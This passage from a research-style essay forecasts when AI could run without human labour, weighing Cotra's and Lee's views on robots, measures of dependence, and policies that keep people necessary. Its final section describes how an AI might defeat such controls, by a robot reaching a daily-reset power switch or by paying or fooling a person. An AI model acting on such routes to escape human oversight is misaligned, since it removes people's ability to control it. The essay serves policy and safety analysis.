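None of these researchers measured how long machines would take to do the physical work. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

Lee's and Cotra's dates are forty years apart mostly because they disagree about robots. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AIs were clever enough within ten years, but he doubts that they would have enough capable robots to operate. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. That isn't especially pessimistic, because if output doubled every year from the 50,000 or so humanoids that factories may make in 2026,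 it would take about 11 years to reach 100 million a year and 14 to reach a billion. Cotra's date is earlier largely because she thinks today's robots may already be good enough for a clever AI to use, in which case the scale-up has already started.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how much companies would gain from automating the last jobs. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers, and if it wouldn't, why automation would bring in more than the savings on wages. Cotra answers that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand, and that automation would let it build more factories in more places. Lee agrees that this would be profitable but suspects that the need for experts' unwritten knowledge holds expansion back. Cotra also gives more weight than Lee does to the chance that a superintelligent AI would avoid using robots by inventing tiny self-copying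 machines.

Cotra and Lee have each made a wrong forecast in the field they know best. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do so for tasks of about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. Lee had expected delivery robots to spread faster than they did. Self-sufficient AI needs both software and robots, so when it arrives depends on whichever develops more slowly. This favours Lee's caution, unless better software makes robots improve much faster than they used to, as Cotra expects.

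Cotra says she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines weren't taking over more of the production process. Lee says he would shorten his if factories turned out large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids, even with clumsy hands, because owners could fit their equipment with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. The evidence from 2026 is mixed by his standard, since humanoid shipments have grown quickly but few of the robots do industrial work.

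Alongside their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière published forecasting questions about robotics with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The answers to questions like these could show who is closer to the truth long before 2036 or 2076, particularly if the questions cover repair costs as well as robot numbers.

### A scorecard for the production stack

Researchers have begun to measure how much of AI research can be automated. Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ lists more than sixty research tasks and grades each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. In _We tried to automate Epoch_, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of Epoch AI's regular work and judged the results by the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. In a smaller trial the previous February, AI had failed every task.

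Nobody seems to publish anything similar for chip plants and power stations. Five measures would cover most of what a reader needs to know.

| Measure | Rough starting point | Who could measure it | Does anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed per unit of computing | 200 per 1,000 H100s' worth | Statistical offices, with a group such as Epoch AI | Only as guesses |
| Unattended running time | Hours or days at most sites | Data-centre owners and utilities | In a few trials |
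| Share of chip-plant and power-plant tasks done by machines | Unknown | Chipmakers and utilities | Not in public |
| Robot repair intervals | A few days for a prototype, in Lee's example | Makers, buyers and insurers | Probably makers, in private |
| Spare parts made without people | Probably almost none | Manufacturers, with outside auditors | Apparently not |

The first starting point is a crude estimate that Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, takes the work of 220,000 people, or one person for every five H100s. This ratio can mislead because it will halve if next year's chips do twice as much computing for the same labour, even though no machine has taken over anybody's job. Whoever publishes it should also give the total number of people and how many of them have skills that take years to learn.

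To measure unattended running time, an owner could keep staff out of a site, with a crew waiting outside, and record how long the site takes to lose a tenth of its output. Microsoft did something similar with servers on the seabed. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory where robots make parts for other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without anyone present. Owners could also check their maintenance logs for the longest time each site has gone without a visit.

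Chipmakers would probably treat the share of their tasks that is automated as a trade secret, but a regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a total. The regulator should also list the tasks that machines still can't do, and how long a plant could run before it needed each one. A single missing task can stop a plant, and neither a percentage nor an average of all five measures would reveal it.

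Repair intervals are easy to check, at least for random faults. If robots run for a total of 3*T* hours without a breakdown, a buyer can be about 95 per cent confident that the average time between breakdowns is at least *T*. Ten robots working day and night would reach 3,000 hours in less than two weeks, enough to support a claim of 1,000 hours. But a two-week test wouldn't reveal a joint that wears out after a year, so somebody also has to run a few robots until they fail. It also matters who does the repair, because a breakdown that other robots can fix in four hours is less of an obstacle to self-sufficiency than one that needs a human technician for ten minutes.

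Spare parts are the hardest to track because few manufacturers know much about their suppliers' suppliers. Auditors could sample parts from a data centre, a power station and a robot, trace each back to the mine, and note every step that a person carried out. They should also record the hours of human work in each part, since these can fall a long way before any part is made without people.

Some of these tests would give an AI practice at surviving without people, which is why Heninger thought it dangerous to ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself. Measuring dependence from logs and audits avoids most of that risk.

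### Signs that mislead

Robot videos are weak evidence unless the maker says how many attempts it filmed and whether a person was controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped to operate them remotely. Even a robot that works by itself can look better than it is. If it succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the company films ten attempts, the company has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one good video.

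Raw robot counts are little better as a measure. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most were vacuum cleaners. They calculate that if humanoid production kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. They don't trust this projection, because the trend started from very few robots.

Progress in software is real, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is becoming less dependent on human infrastructure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Forecasts based only on such results would probably put the end of the dependence too early. But faster AI research could also improve the software that controls robots, so forecasts based only on how badly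 today's robots perform might put it too late.

### Keeping people necessary on purpose

People could also delay self-sufficient AI by choosing not to automate some work, such as maintaining power plants. But Cotra thinks AIs might find a creative way to manage if the people doing that work died.

One version would be very cheap. A law could require every large data centre to have a mechanical switch that cuts the power unless a person resets it each day. Employing twenty people at a site for $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Colossus 2 costs about $7 billion a year if it lasts five years, so the rule would add about 0.04 per cent to that cost.

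But any robot that could reach the switch would end this dependence, and so would a person whom the AI had paid or fooled. An AI would find it harder to escape depending on people for a difficult job, such as replacing a large transformer or servicing a lithography machine, if it had neither the machines nor the experience to do it. Reserving such jobs for people would slow the economy much more, because the supply of trained people would limit how fast everything else could grow. If this lowered an automated economy's growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40 a year, the economy would be about 40 per cent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. People would also go on dying in dangerous work, such as power-line repair, that robots could do instead.

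Cotra expects competition to overcome such restraint. She thinks that once AI can do all the work, AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate, and regulation and habit will delay them by at most a couple of years. The industry likes new technology, is less regulated than consumer businesses, and can take over the work of a supplier that automates too slowly.

Laws and union contracts have preserved human jobs in other industries, though. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol pumps since 1949. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024 and later won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. But an AI company could avoid similar restrictions by building its next data centre in another country, whereas drivers in New Jersey have to fill up nearby.

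A rule about data centres would therefore need many countries to agree. A rule that only people may service the most advanced lithography machines might need only the Netherlands and a few of ASML's main customers, and it would last until somebody built a rival supply chain. It would also take years to affect an AI that already had plenty of chips. The rule would be easiest to pass now, while no machine can do the work and no company would have to give anything up.
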